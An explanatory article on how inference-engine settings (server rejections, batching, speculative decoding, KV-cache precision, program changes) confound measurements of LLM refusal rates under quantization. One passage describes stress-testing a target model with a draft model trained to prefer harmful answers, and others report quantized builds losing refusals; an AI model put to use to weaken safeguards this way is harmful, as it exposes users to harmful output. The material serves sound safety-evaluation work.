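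Engines may also offer several kernels for the same operation at the same precision. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing only the attention backend inside one engine altered the generated text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. An attention backend is the set of kernels for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Engines often select it automatically from the GPU type and the model's configuration, so the tester should set it by hand or copy the choice from the start-up log. A changed text doesn't necessarily mean a changed refusal, as Kaya's null build shows, but when about half the texts change, testers have no reason to expect matching replies from one program under two configurations.

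### Requests that never reach the model

Besides running the model, most engines act as servers that receive requests, check them and pass them to the model. A server can reject a request that the model would have handled. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, found this while testing whether small models can use tools. A model uses a tool by writing a structured command, for example to open a file, which a surrounding program carries out.

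They sent the same kind of request, with a list of the available tools, to four engines in their default configuration:

| Engine | Result |
|---|---|
| Ollama 0.30.8 | Accepted the request for Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama-3.2, rejected it for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 |
| llama.cpp | Accepted it for all four, with the same weight files as Ollama |
| vLLM | Rejected it for both models they tried, Qwen2.5-Coder and Phi-3 |
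| SGLang | Accepted it for the same two models, but returned the tool call as plain text |

When a request includes tools, Ollama checks the model's template for a sign of tool support. If it finds none, it returns an error without running the model. vLLM rejects such a request for any model until the user sets two start-up options.

After several failed attempts, the test program hid the problem by writing a general error message into the transcript as if the model had said it. Anyone counting tool calls in the transcript would have concluded that Phi-3 and Gemma-3 scored 0%. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the text of the prompt instead, Phi-3 produced valid calls 38% of the time. The 4-billion-weight Gemma-3 produced them in every turn it completed, though about half of its turns had no response.

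In a safety test, this error would look like good behaviour. Suppose a tester checks whether a model will use an email tool to send threats and counts every reply without a tool call as a refusal. If the server rejects every request, the model gets a refusal rate of 100%. If the original model runs in llama.cpp and the 4-bit copy runs in Ollama, and only Ollama rejects the requests, quantization would seem to have made the model safer. Tang and Zheng recommend recording rejected requests, timeouts and empty responses as separate outcomes, and attributing a 0% tool-call rate to the model only after ruling these out.

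They also recommend using one interface for all models in a standardized comparison, although their results show that this can put one model at a disadvantage. Llama-3.2, which has built-in support for tool calls, produced valid calls 82% of the time when the request used that support and the prompt also explained the format, but only 44% when the tools appeared in the prompt alone. The two methods gave similar results for the Qwen models. This problem matters less when comparing two copies of one model, because both should have the same built-in support.

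The percentages are rough because Tang and Zheng ran only eight episodes per model, at a temperature of 1. They also depend on whether turns are pooled or averaged by episode. The smallest Qwen model made valid calls in 85% of all its turns but averaged only 34% per episode, because one episode with 41 mostly repetitive turns dominated the total. The rejections, however, happened every time with that version of Ollama.

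Servers can also ignore part of a request without returning an error. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) reports that when a request calls for JSON output, llama.cpp enforces the format token by token, while mlx_lm, Apple's program for running models in MLX, ignores the instruction. A safety judge that has to return its labels in JSON could therefore work in llama.cpp and return nothing usable in mlx_lm.

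### What published papers document

Readers can account for the engine's effect only if they know which one the researchers used. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to identify 9,018 in which the researchers had run an open model themselves, and checked a random sample of its decisions by hand.

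| What the paper provides | Papers | What they document |
|---|---|---|
| No link to code | 2,257 | 820 name the engine in the text |
| A GitHub link to a deleted or empty repository, or one without code | 460 | 180 name the engine in the text |
| A GitHub link to actual code | 5,638 | 3,860 include a list of required software or a similar file |
| A link to another site | 663 | Not assessed |

Only 43% of the 9,018 papers are therefore known to come with a description of the software environment. A list that says "vllm" without a version number counted as a description, even though it installs whatever release is current on the day someone uses it. Pape and colleagues don't report how many papers with working code name the engine in the text, so the share of all papers that name it is unknown.

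Pape and colleagues found 200 engines in January 2026, and 44 had no changes to their main code for six months, so an engine chosen at random would be a poor substitute for one that a paper doesn't name. In that case, they advise rerunning the paper's model in one's own engine instead of comparing new results with the published score. They also ask researchers to publish the score for each question. With those scores for both arms, a reader can count the flips in each direction and run the McNemar test without repeating the experiment.

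## Batching, speculative decoding and cache precision

An inference server usually groups waiting requests into a batch, because a GPU can often generate the next token for 16 conversations in little more time than for one. The batch size depends on how many other requests have arrived, and it can change the reply to a prompt even at temperature 0 with the same weights, program, GPU and decoding settings.

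### How batch size changes a sum

Suppose a GPU has to add 1.0, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in bf16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use these three numbers to show that the order matters:

| Order | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large number first | 1.0 + 0.0016 rounds to 1.0, and 1.0 + 0.0027 rounds to 1.0 | 1.0 |
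| Small numbers first | 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043, and 1.0 + 0.0043 rounds to 1.0078 | 1.0078 |

A large batch contains enough sums to keep every GPU core busy, so each core can work through whole sums from start to finish. A single request would leave some cores idle, so many kernels split each sum between cores. One core might take the 1.0 and another the two small numbers, and the kernel then adds the subtotals. The same request would get 1.0 in a large batch and 1.0078 on its own. With 32-bit running totals, the differences are much smaller, but they can still change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

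Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes varying replies to the same request to changes in batch size. It uses two short tests to dispute a common explanation, the unpredictable timing of parallel threads on the GPU. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time. But multiplying one row of a 2,048-row matrix separately gave different values from multiplying the whole matrix and reading off that row. The largest difference was 1,669, in a test where single products ran as high as a million. A server that receives the same requests in the same batches therefore gives the same replies, but in practice batch size varies with load.

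### Deterministic modes and their cost

The remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab identifies three operations that need one: matrix multiplication, attention, and RMSNorm, a step that rescales the activations. The fixed order makes the kernel slower, because it can no longer use the fastest way to divide the work for each batch size.

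In a larger test, 1,000 requests with the same prompt produced 80 different replies with the default kernels, but identical replies with batch-invariant kernels, according to Zhu (2025) in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of the company's work under the same title. The company also published code that runs Qwen3-8B deterministically in vLLM, according to Willison (2025).

vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode of its own, which the user turns on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. SGLang has a deterministic mode too, which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes as building on Thinking Machines Lab's work. Figures for the cost are scarce. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells a code-editing model, puts the overhead at about 34%. A one-hour test would then take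 about 80 minutes, which most testers could afford more easily than a company serving millions of users.

Even in these modes, the result can change with a different GPU model or software release. The mode also has to cover the separate kernels for 4-bit weights. A tester can check this by sending 50 prompts to each arm one at a time and then all at once. If any output differs between the two runs, the mode isn't working for that arm.

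### How far scores move across GPUs and batch sizes

Yuan and colleagues measured the drift in vLLM with greedy decoding. They ran four models in 12 configurations, covering two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on AIME'24 (30 competition maths problems) and MATH500 (500 easier ones):

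| Model | AIME'24, bf16 | MATH500, bf16 | AIME'24, fp16 | MATH500, fp16 | AIME'24, fp32 | MATH500, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the figure of 9.15 is less alarming than it looks. The same model varied by about 1 point on the 500 problems of MATH500.

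The two DeepSeek models drift more because they are reasoning models. They write thousands of tokens, which gives a reply more chances to diverge, and their two most probable next tokens are often nearly tied. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one configuration, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. A chat model usually starts to refuse within its first few words, so there are fewer tokens in which drift can build up before the refusal. A reasoning model that deliberates before refusing is probably more affected.

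Precision matters because bf16 keeps only 7 binary digits after the leading one, compared with 10 in fp16 and 23 in fp32. Yuan and colleagues recommend fp32 for anyone who relies on a single greedy run. Their tool, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but does all arithmetic in 32 bits. Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits makes a baseline easier to reproduce, though few users run their models that way.

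### Batching and refusals

None of these benchmarks measures refusal. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) brings together four studies that do. The studies use greedy decoding and compare the labels each prompt gets under different batch conditions.

The initial study covered three models with 1 to 3 billion weights and 31,410 scored replies. Under an automatic scorer, 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels changed with the batch. A reviewer then read 63 of the changed replies and found a real change in behaviour in only 17. The others were scoring errors, such as when a model refused both times in different words. The corrected safety rate, which depends on this one reviewer's judgement, is about 0.16%. That is close to the uncorrected capability rate, so most of the apparent difference may have come from the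 scorer.

A larger study of 15 models found that safety labels didn't generally change more often than capability labels (the ratio was 0.94). The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. More labels moved towards refusal (159) than towards compliance (81). A model's sensitivity correlated with the share of its replies whose text changed (0.91), but the type of safety training didn't predict it.

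That correlation is partly built in, since a label can change only if the text does. This study also relied on automatic scoring, and a scorer that misclassifies reworded refusals will make more errors on models whose wording changes more. The share of changed texts is still a useful warning sign, because measuring it doesn't require a scorer.

Another of the studies tested whether a request's result depends on which other requests share its batch. It found no overall effect, although it could only have detected one of 4.7 points or more. Of the 31 labels that changed, 28 moved towards compliance, but Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases and doesn't consider the evidence strong enough to act on.

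The clearest evidence about the cause comes from rerunning 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the initial study:

| vLLM 0.19.1 on an H100 | Changed texts | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard kernels | 25 of 55 | 22 of 55 |
| Batch-invariant kernels | 0 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

Kadadekar chose these prompts for being unstable, so the 22 of 55 can't be used to estimate how often batching changes a refusal. But with the same prompts, weights and GPU, there were no changes once the order of addition was fixed, so the kernels caused these flips, at least on this setup.

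Kadadekar advises testing refusals at the batch setting users will get, on the same model and kernels, with capability prompts as a control. A refusal rate measured one prompt at a time reflects a lightly loaded server, and the rate may be slightly different on a busy one.

### Speculative decoding

Many engines can also speed up a large model with the help of a small one. In speculative decoding, the small model is called the draft and the model under test is the target:

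1. The draft writes the next few tokens, for example five.
2. The target processes all five in one pass and computes which token it would have chosen at each position.
3. The engine keeps the draft's tokens up to the first disagreement and inserts the target's choice there.
4. The draft continues from that point.

Speculative decoding saves time because the target model can check five drafted tokens in little more time than it needs to generate one. At temperature 0, the engine keeps only the tokens that the target would have generated on its own, so with exact arithmetic the reply would be the same as without a draft. But checking several positions at once can change the rounding, as a larger batch does, so the output can still differ when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores.

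*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often speculative decoding changes a model's replies, using three pairs of Llama and Qwen models in vLLM 0.19. Of 2,859 replies, 2,592 (90.66%) were byte-identical to those of the target model alone. The safety label changed for 10 of the other 267, or 0.35% of all replies. In all three pairs, the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was the same with and without a draft model.

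Kadadekar tested whether a draft model without safety training could lead the target into harmful replies by training a draft to prefer harmful answers. On its own, this draft refused 2% of AdvBench requests, compared with 93% for the original draft. The target produced identical text with either draft in all 4,006 samples. A 4-bit draft also gave the same text. Presumably the target checks the same number of tokens per pass whichever draft wrote them, so the order of addition doesn't change. Anyone repeating this test should check the share of draft tokens that the target accepts, because if a very different draft has the same acceptance rate, the server may not have loaded it.

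Changing the arithmetic from fp16 to bf16 altered far more replies. The paper's abstract gives 36% to 53% as the share of output that changed, but its detailed results give the same range as the share of replies that stayed identical. The largest shift in a safety score was 2.7 points, on jailbreak prompts. Kadadekar reports that this passed an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of more than 3 points. That is hard to believe with only 120 jailbreak prompts, because 2.7 points is about three prompts and one more would exceed the 3-point limit.

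The results apply only to temperature 0. One run tested a 70-billion-parameter target model only with a draft model, so it can't show whether speculative decoding changed anything for that model.

### A quantized cache

A model uses all the earlier tokens to generate each new one. To avoid recomputing them, the engine stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in each layer. This KV cache grows with the length of the conversation and can take up a lot of memory, so engines include an option to store it in fewer bits.

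Storing the key-value cache at lower precision is also quantization, even though it happens while the model runs and doesn't change the weight file. A tester could therefore verify the checksum of a 16-bit model and still be running a partly quantized one.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) kept the weights of 11 models at 16 bits and rounded only the cached keys and values. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 320 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours. The numbers of flips are calculated from the published rates.

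| Cache | Refusal rate | Flips to compliance | Flips to refusal | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 65.3% | – | – | 6.4 |
| 8-bit | 64.4% | 5 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 4-bit | 65.0% | 11 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 3-bit | 76.6% | 25 | 61 | 31.0 |
| 2-bit | 34.7% | 151 | 53 | 1,634 |

At 8 and 4 bits, the refusal rate stays almost the same, although 21 labels change at 4 bits. At 2 bits, it falls from 65.3% to 34.7%. But with a perplexity of 1,634, the model barely works at 2 bits, and in another test the same setting "refused" 85.2% of harmless prompts, up from 7.6%. Many of the 2-bit labels were probably assigned to garbled output, as they would be for one of Patodiya's broken files, so the drop in refusals doesn't show how much of the safety training survived.

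Models start to degrade at different cache precisions. Gemma-2-9B refused 71.6% of the HarmBench requests with a 3-bit cache, compared with 72.8% at 16 bits. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 62.5% to 18.1% with a 4-bit cache, at which its perplexity was about 45,000.

Xu and colleagues argue that safety can also collapse while perplexity looks normal. In their main example, Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache complied with 15.2% of the AdvBench requests it had originally refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. However, this measure leaves out requests that the model originally complied with and then refused. The overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, so about 50 prompts flipped to compliance and 44 to refusal. An exact McNemar test on that split gives *p* of about 0.6. The result is evidence that many individual responses changed, but hardly any evidence of a net loss of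 safety.

A test with a real vLLM setting is more worrying. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on 100 AdvBench requests with two 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache:

| Cache format in vLLM 0.13.0 | Refusal rate | Flips to compliance | Flips to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 99% | – | – |
| FP8 e4m3 | 93% | 7 | 1 |
| FP8 e5m2 | 69% | 30 | 0 |

Both formats use 8 bits, but e4m3 keeps three binary digits after the leading one and e5m2 keeps only two. The 6-point drop with e4m3 could be chance (*p* = 0.07), but the 30-point drop with e5m2 could not. A test report should therefore name the exact format instead of just saying "8-bit cache".

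The study also shows the risk of reusing an old baseline. Xu and colleagues ran a 7-bit cache test in a new container session and repeated the 16-bit baseline there. The baseline scored 63.96% on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, down from 69.50% in the earlier session. They attribute the gap to numerical differences between the environments. If they had run only the 7-bit test in the new session and compared it with the old baseline, up to 5.5 points of the measured loss could have come from the change of session.

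### Settings to fix and settings to record

How much these settings matter depends on the size of the effect a tester wants to detect. In a set of 400 prompts, a 2-point drop in refusals is a net change of 8 prompts, and the 10.3-point shift that Kaya found in one 4-bit build would be about 41. Batching would change fewer than one label in 400 at Kadadekar's corrected rate, but 9 or 10 in the most sensitive of the 15 models. Speculative decoding would change one or two. Most of these changes would partly cancel out, so neither batching nor speculative decoding is likely to explain a large shift, but either could change a borderline result. A badly chosen cache format can produce a bigger shift than most weight quantization.

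| Setting | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache format | Fix, at 16 bits unless users will run another | An FP8 format cost one model 30 points |
| fp16 or bf16 arithmetic | Fix where both arms allow it | Changes about half of all replies |
| GPU model and number of GPUs | Fix | Can change the order of addition |
| Number of simultaneous requests | Fix, or record if a batch-invariant mode has passed a check in both arms | Changes the batch size |
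| Speculative decoding on or off | Fix | Changed 9% of replies and 0.35% of safety labels |
| Choice of draft model | Record | Made no difference at temperature 0 in Kadadekar's test |
| Random seed | Record | Has no role in greedy decoding |

Some of these settings can differ between the arms even if the tester doesn't change them. A 16-bit model may need two GPUs where its 4-bit copy fits on one. If both run on a single GPU, the 4-bit copy leaves more memory for the cache, so the server can fit more requests in each batch. Xu and colleagues' script processed four prompts at a time but fell back to one whenever the GPU ran out of memory, which could happen in only one arm. Capping simultaneous requests at a number the 16-bit model can handle comfortably prevents these differences in batch size.

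Running one request at a time, or using a verified batch-invariant mode, best isolates the effect of rounding the weights. Someone deciding whether to release the 4-bit copy also needs a run at the batch size and cache format that users will get. Running the full-precision model under both setups shows how many refusals change because of the serving setup alone.

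## What published quantization audits held fixed

An audit of quantization should change the weights and leave everything else alone. This is hard when the audit covers several file formats, because many run in only one or two programs. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format. In seven of the 11 builds made with two popular 4-bit methods, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held up. Refusal rates changed far less in most GGUF builds. The paper doesn't identify the program that ran the full-precision baselines, but two technical reports with the same figures do, and they show that the format and the program changed together.

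### The 51 combinations

Kadadekar tested six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. Each had six or seven GGUF builds, ranging from 16 or 8 bits down to Q2_K. The other 11 builds used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. AWQ rescales the weights that multiply the largest activations before rounding, to reduce their rounding error. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights step by step and adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far.

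According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which gives the details of the safety runs, every build received the same harmful prompts at temperature 0, with at most 256 new tokens. A set of about 15 keyword patterns then counted the refusals. The table shows the change from each model's baseline, in percentage points:

| Model | Baseline refusal rate | GGUF Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
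| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6% | −3.2 | −61.8 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4% | −10.0 | −22.7 | −20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1% | −4.1 | −24.5 | −47.7 |
| phi-2 | 58.6% | −3.6 | not made | −55.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | −1.4 | −15.9 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2% | +1.4 | −14 | −19 |

Kadadekar calls a build a hidden danger if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while its quality score fell by no more than 2. The quality score, BERTScore, measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning. All the AWQ and GPTQ builds in the table meet this definition except the four Qwen builds, whose quality also fell.

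Even the smallest of these losses is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each rate covers 220 prompts, so Mistral-7B's recognized refusals fell from 52 to 25 with GPTQ. The reports don't show which prompts changed. In the worst case for the finding, all 52 refusals changed to compliance and 25 other prompts changed from compliance to refusal. Even then, the exact McNemar test would give a *p* of about 0.003.

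### Which program ran the baselines

Kadadekar's appendix says that GGUF files ran in llama.cpp through Ollama, AWQ files in AutoAWQ and GPTQ files in AutoGPTQ. For the baseline, the paper specifies only the 16-bit version "when available" and otherwise the highest precision retained. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) fills the gap:

| Arm | File | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the four smaller models | 16-bit GGUF | Ollama |
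| Baseline for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 8-bit GGUF, because no 16-bit Ollama version was available | Ollama |
| Other GGUF builds | 2 to 8 bits | Ollama |
| AWQ builds | 4 bits, made for the study with AutoAWQ's default settings | Transformers |
| GPTQ builds | 4 bits, made for the study with AutoGPTQ's default settings | Transformers |

The GGUF builds of the four smaller models have baselines that ran in the same engine. For the two larger models, the comparison uses only Ollama but measures only the loss below 8 bits. All 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, while their baselines ran in Ollama. Banterhearts acknowledges that this difference in software may have contributed to the gaps.

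The missing arm is a same-engine baseline for these builds: the original 16-bit model in Transformers, with the same prompts and scoring. Here are three invented results for Llama-3.2-1B, whose rate fell from 93.6% in Ollama to 31.8% with AWQ:

| 16-bit model in Transformers (invented) | Lost with the change of program | Lost with AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 points | 58.2 points |
| 60% | 33.6 points | 28.2 points |
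| 35% | 58.6 points | 3.2 points |

Kadadekar loaded the 16-bit versions of all six models from Hugging Face and compared their internal values with those of the AWQ and GPTQ builds to look for causes inside the models. This was most of the work needed for the missing arm, which only required having the same 16-bit versions answer the 220 prompts as well.

### How much the program might explain

Several results suggest that something besides rounding changed, the clearest being that some scores improved. For Llama-3.2-1B, BERTScore rose by 8.3 points with AWQ and 8.5 with GPTQ, while no GGUF build gained more than 1.9. ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference, rose by about 26 and 27 points, respectively. Rounding might raise a score slightly by luck, but gains this large look more like the effect of a different prompt format or answer length.

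Banterhearts attributes the gains in quality scores to the model complying with harmful prompts instead of giving short refusals that score badly. But those scores come from a separate set of prompts, such as factual questions and requests for summaries, so more compliance with harmful requests couldn't have raised them.

On four of the five models with both an AWQ and a GPTQ build, the two builds' refusal rates also fell by similar amounts, within 7 points of each other. A change of inference software would produce this pattern because it would affect both builds alike. A weakness shared by the two methods, such as coarse rounding at 4 bits, would produce it too.

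Banterhearts' earlier comparison of Llama 3.2 1B in vLLM and Ollama supports the same conclusion. The unquantized model had the lower safety score, so quantization can't have caused the gap.

Kadadekar's internal comparisons ran both versions in the same library. One compared the refusal direction, the direction in which a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Every quantized build's refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's, where 1 means identical. Neither this measure nor the shift in the first token's probabilities distinguished the hidden-danger builds from the others. That would make sense if much of the danger came from the change of program, which these comparisons left out. But with 17 cells, they could easily have missed a real link, and a model can keep its refusal direction and still refuse less.

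Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 24.5 points with AWQ and 47.7 with GPTQ. Both builds ran in Transformers, so a difference between Ollama and Transformers can't explain GPTQ's extra 23-point loss. GPTQ's rounding is the most likely cause, although each method also has its own routines for multiplying 4-bit weights.

This suggests that GPTQ itself damaged at least one model and that the program or prompt format contributed to some of the other losses, but the size of that contribution can't be measured without the missing arm. Banterhearts's claim that the two formats "destroy safety alignment" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

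### Keyword patterns and two judges

The scoring changed too, in ways that the headline figures hide. Kadadekar names Google's Gemma 3 12B as the primary judge, but the losses of 12 to 68 points match the keyword column in Banterhearts' tables. The judge's figures are often smaller:

| Build | Change by keyword patterns | Change by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | −61.8 | −37.4 |
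| phi-2, GPTQ | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GGUF Q3_K_S | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GGUF Q2_K | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GGUF Q2_K | −56.8 | −2.3 |

Keyword patterns miss refusals whose wording they don't include. The original Llama-3.2-1B usually began refusals with "I can't assist with", while its GPTQ build tended to use "I can't fulfill that". If the patterns include only the first phrase, a change of wording counts as a loss of safety. For Mistral-7B at its 8-bit baseline, the patterns flagged 23.6% of replies as refusals, while the judge flagged 91.3%.

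The last row is harder to interpret. The 2-bit Llama lost most of its refusals according to the keyword count, but almost none according to the judge. The model may have refused in wording the keywords missed, or the judge may have labelled incoherent text as refusal. The second explanation is plausible because the quality score fell by 9.6 points, but somebody would have to read the replies to find out.

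The judge also varied. Each build has 468 replies to judge, and the Gemma files contain 17,316 labels, exactly enough for 37 of the 51 builds. The remaining 14 are the GGUF versions of the two Llama models, including their baselines. Banterhearts lists Qwen2.5-7B as the judge for the first round of tests, which covered these models. For Llama, the judge's column therefore seems to compare a baseline labelled by Qwen with AWQ and GPTQ builds labelled by Gemma. If Qwen was more likely than Gemma to label a reply a refusal, the column overstates the losses.

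A second check makes it unlikely that the judge explains the whole result. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies, and its labels matched the originals on 89.9% of them. The nine hidden-danger builds and the one borderline case all kept their original categories.

The judge matters most for the GGUF builds, where the program stayed the same. Only two of them count as hidden dangers, Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S and Qwen2.5-7B at Q2_K. By the judge's labels, each lost 3.6 points, or 8 of 220 prompts, well below Kadadekar's 10-point threshold. So every hidden danger with a large loss by the judge's labels is an AWQ or GPTQ build, for which the program also changed.

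### A failed build in another audit

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested fewer models but more methods:

| | Kadadekar | Al Hakim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights | Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B |
| Quantization | GGUF, AWQ, GPTQ | FP8, LLM.int8(), SmoothQuant, GPTQ, AWQ |
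| Baseline | 16-bit for four models, 8-bit for two | Full precision for all three |
| Languages of the safety tests | English | English, Korean, Arabic |
| Labels for harmful prompts | Refusal or compliance | Safe, unsafe or invalid |
| Main result | Large refusal losses with AWQ and GPTQ, small ones with most GGUF builds | Fairness and safety got worse, and safety most of all outside English |

They also found dynamic methods more stable than static ones. Dynamic methods set the scale for rounding activations separately for each input, while static methods fix their scales in advance. Bit width may explain part of the difference, because LLM.int8() is a dynamic 8-bit method, while GPTQ and AWQ are static and usually store weights in 4 bits.

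SmoothQuant should help to separate the two explanations, because it typically uses 8 bits with scales fixed in advance, but its Gemma-7B build failed. On the safety test, 0% of the replies were safe and 99.8% were invalid, meaning that the test could not assess them. As with the broken files that Patodiya found, the failure could be mistaken for a collapse of safety training (no safe replies) or for exceptional safety (at most 0.2% unsafe replies).

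The same build seems to have improved on the fairness tests. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a pair, and the ideal score is 50%. Gemma scored 60.9% at full precision and 43.6% with SmoothQuant, which counts as an improvement because it is closer to 50%. The score moved by 17.4 points, while none of the other 14 quantized builds moved by more than 3.6. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so a broken model can score well on this test.

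StereoSet, a test that combines stereotyping with basic language ability, showed little sign of a problem. Gemma's score fell from 66.8 to 65.8. Al Hakim and colleagues computed these fairness scores from the probabilities the model assigns to given sentences, so the model didn't have to write anything. A build can pass such a test and still produce unusable replies, so checking a few generated answers is better.

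Why the build failed is unclear, but the way SmoothQuant works suggests one possibility:

1. A few activations are much larger than the rest, which makes it hard to round them all on one scale.
2. SmoothQuant divides the large ones by a factor, say 4, and multiplies the matching weights by 4. Before rounding, the product stays the same.
3. To carry out the division, it usually changes the multipliers in the normalization step just before.

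Gemma stores these multipliers minus one, so a multiplier of 1.5 appears in the file as 0.5. Dividing the multiplier by 4 should give 0.375. A script written for Llama would instead divide the stored 0.5 by 4, which gives 0.125 and a multiplier of 1.125, three times too large. This would explain why Llama and Qwen changed only slightly in the fairness tests after SmoothQuant. This is a guess, and checking it would require the conversion code.

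Whatever the cause, averaging over the three models would make one failed conversion look like a general finding about SmoothQuant. The row should stay in the table, labeled as a failed build and kept separate from the rates for working builds.

Al Hakim and colleagues describe earlier results on post-training quantization as inconclusive. In their account, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that moderate quantization may make a model harder to jailbreak, while excessive quantization makes it easier. Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) found that methods such as GPTQ and AWQ can make a model more resistant to attacks developed on other models but more vulnerable to direct ones. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) found that quantization can weaken safety training, with more variation between methods in small models than in large ones. Some of these differences are probably real, but two studies of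 the same model can also disagree because one changed the inference software along with the format and the other didn't.

### The effect of the weights and the effect of the package

Whether Kadadekar's comparison is flawed depends on the question. Some researchers want to know what rounding does to the weights, while others want to know what users get when they download a format and run it in its usual program.

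Al Hakim and colleagues need the first answer, because they propose a repair. Their method finds the weights that matter most for safety and fairness, keeps these at 16 bits and stores the rest in 4. It gives each weight *θ* a safety score,

SafeScore(*θ*) = I_safe(*θ*) − β × I_gen(*θ*).

I_safe is a weight's average squared gradient on a set of harmful requests. It measures how sharply the model's error on that set responds to a small change in the weight. I_gen is the same quantity for ordinary conversations, and the method subtracts β times I_gen from I_safe to score the weight. If β is 1, a weight with an I_safe of 0.9 and an I_gen of 0.2 scores 0.7, while a weight with 0.9 for both scores 0, so the method protects the first. It adds a fairness score of the same form and ranks all the weights by the total.

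Keeping more weights at 16 bits can repair the damage only if rounding caused it. If refusals fell because the system prompt was missing, the repair would use more memory without fixing the problem. An effect of the weights should also carry over to other inference programs better than one that depends on a single program's defaults.

The case for testing the package is that nobody uses weights alone. A file runs with a chat template, in a particular program, with that program's defaults, and a person who receives harmful advice doesn't care which of these caused it. A laboratory that removes these differences might report that AWQ is harmless and still miss a failure that affects everyone who runs the file in the usual way.

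A package result can change with the next release of the program, and the loss it measures may have a much simpler remedy than giving up the format. If a template caused most of the loss in Llama-3.2-1B, the right response is to correct the template. Banterhearts instead advises AWQ and GPTQ users to consider GGUF.

Both questions are legitimate, but they need different baselines:

| Question | Compare the quantized build with | Other settings |
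|---|---|---|
| Did rounding the weights change refusals? | The original weights in the same program | Identical, down to the prompt's token IDs |
| Which of two downloads refuses more? | The other download in its usual program | As users would have them |
| Did refusals change when a company switched formats? | The company's previous setup | As deployed before and after |

The second comparison needs no full-precision model. In Kadadekar's data, Llama-3.2-1B refused 90.5% of the harmful prompts as a Q4_K_M file in Ollama and 31.8% as an AWQ file in Transformers, judged by keyword patterns. This is a valid comparison of the two packages, and anyone choosing between them has good reason to test the AWQ package more closely. It is weaker evidence about AWQ in vLLM, another program that Banterhearts lists as usual for the format.

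Kadadekar's main conclusion is about packages, so it holds even though the program changed. A company that moved from the 16-bit Ollama version of Llama-3.2-3B to the AWQ build would have seen almost no change in BERTScore but a 23-point drop in refusals by either scoring method. Whatever caused the drop, the company could not have detected it from the quality scores, so good scores are no reason to skip a safety test.

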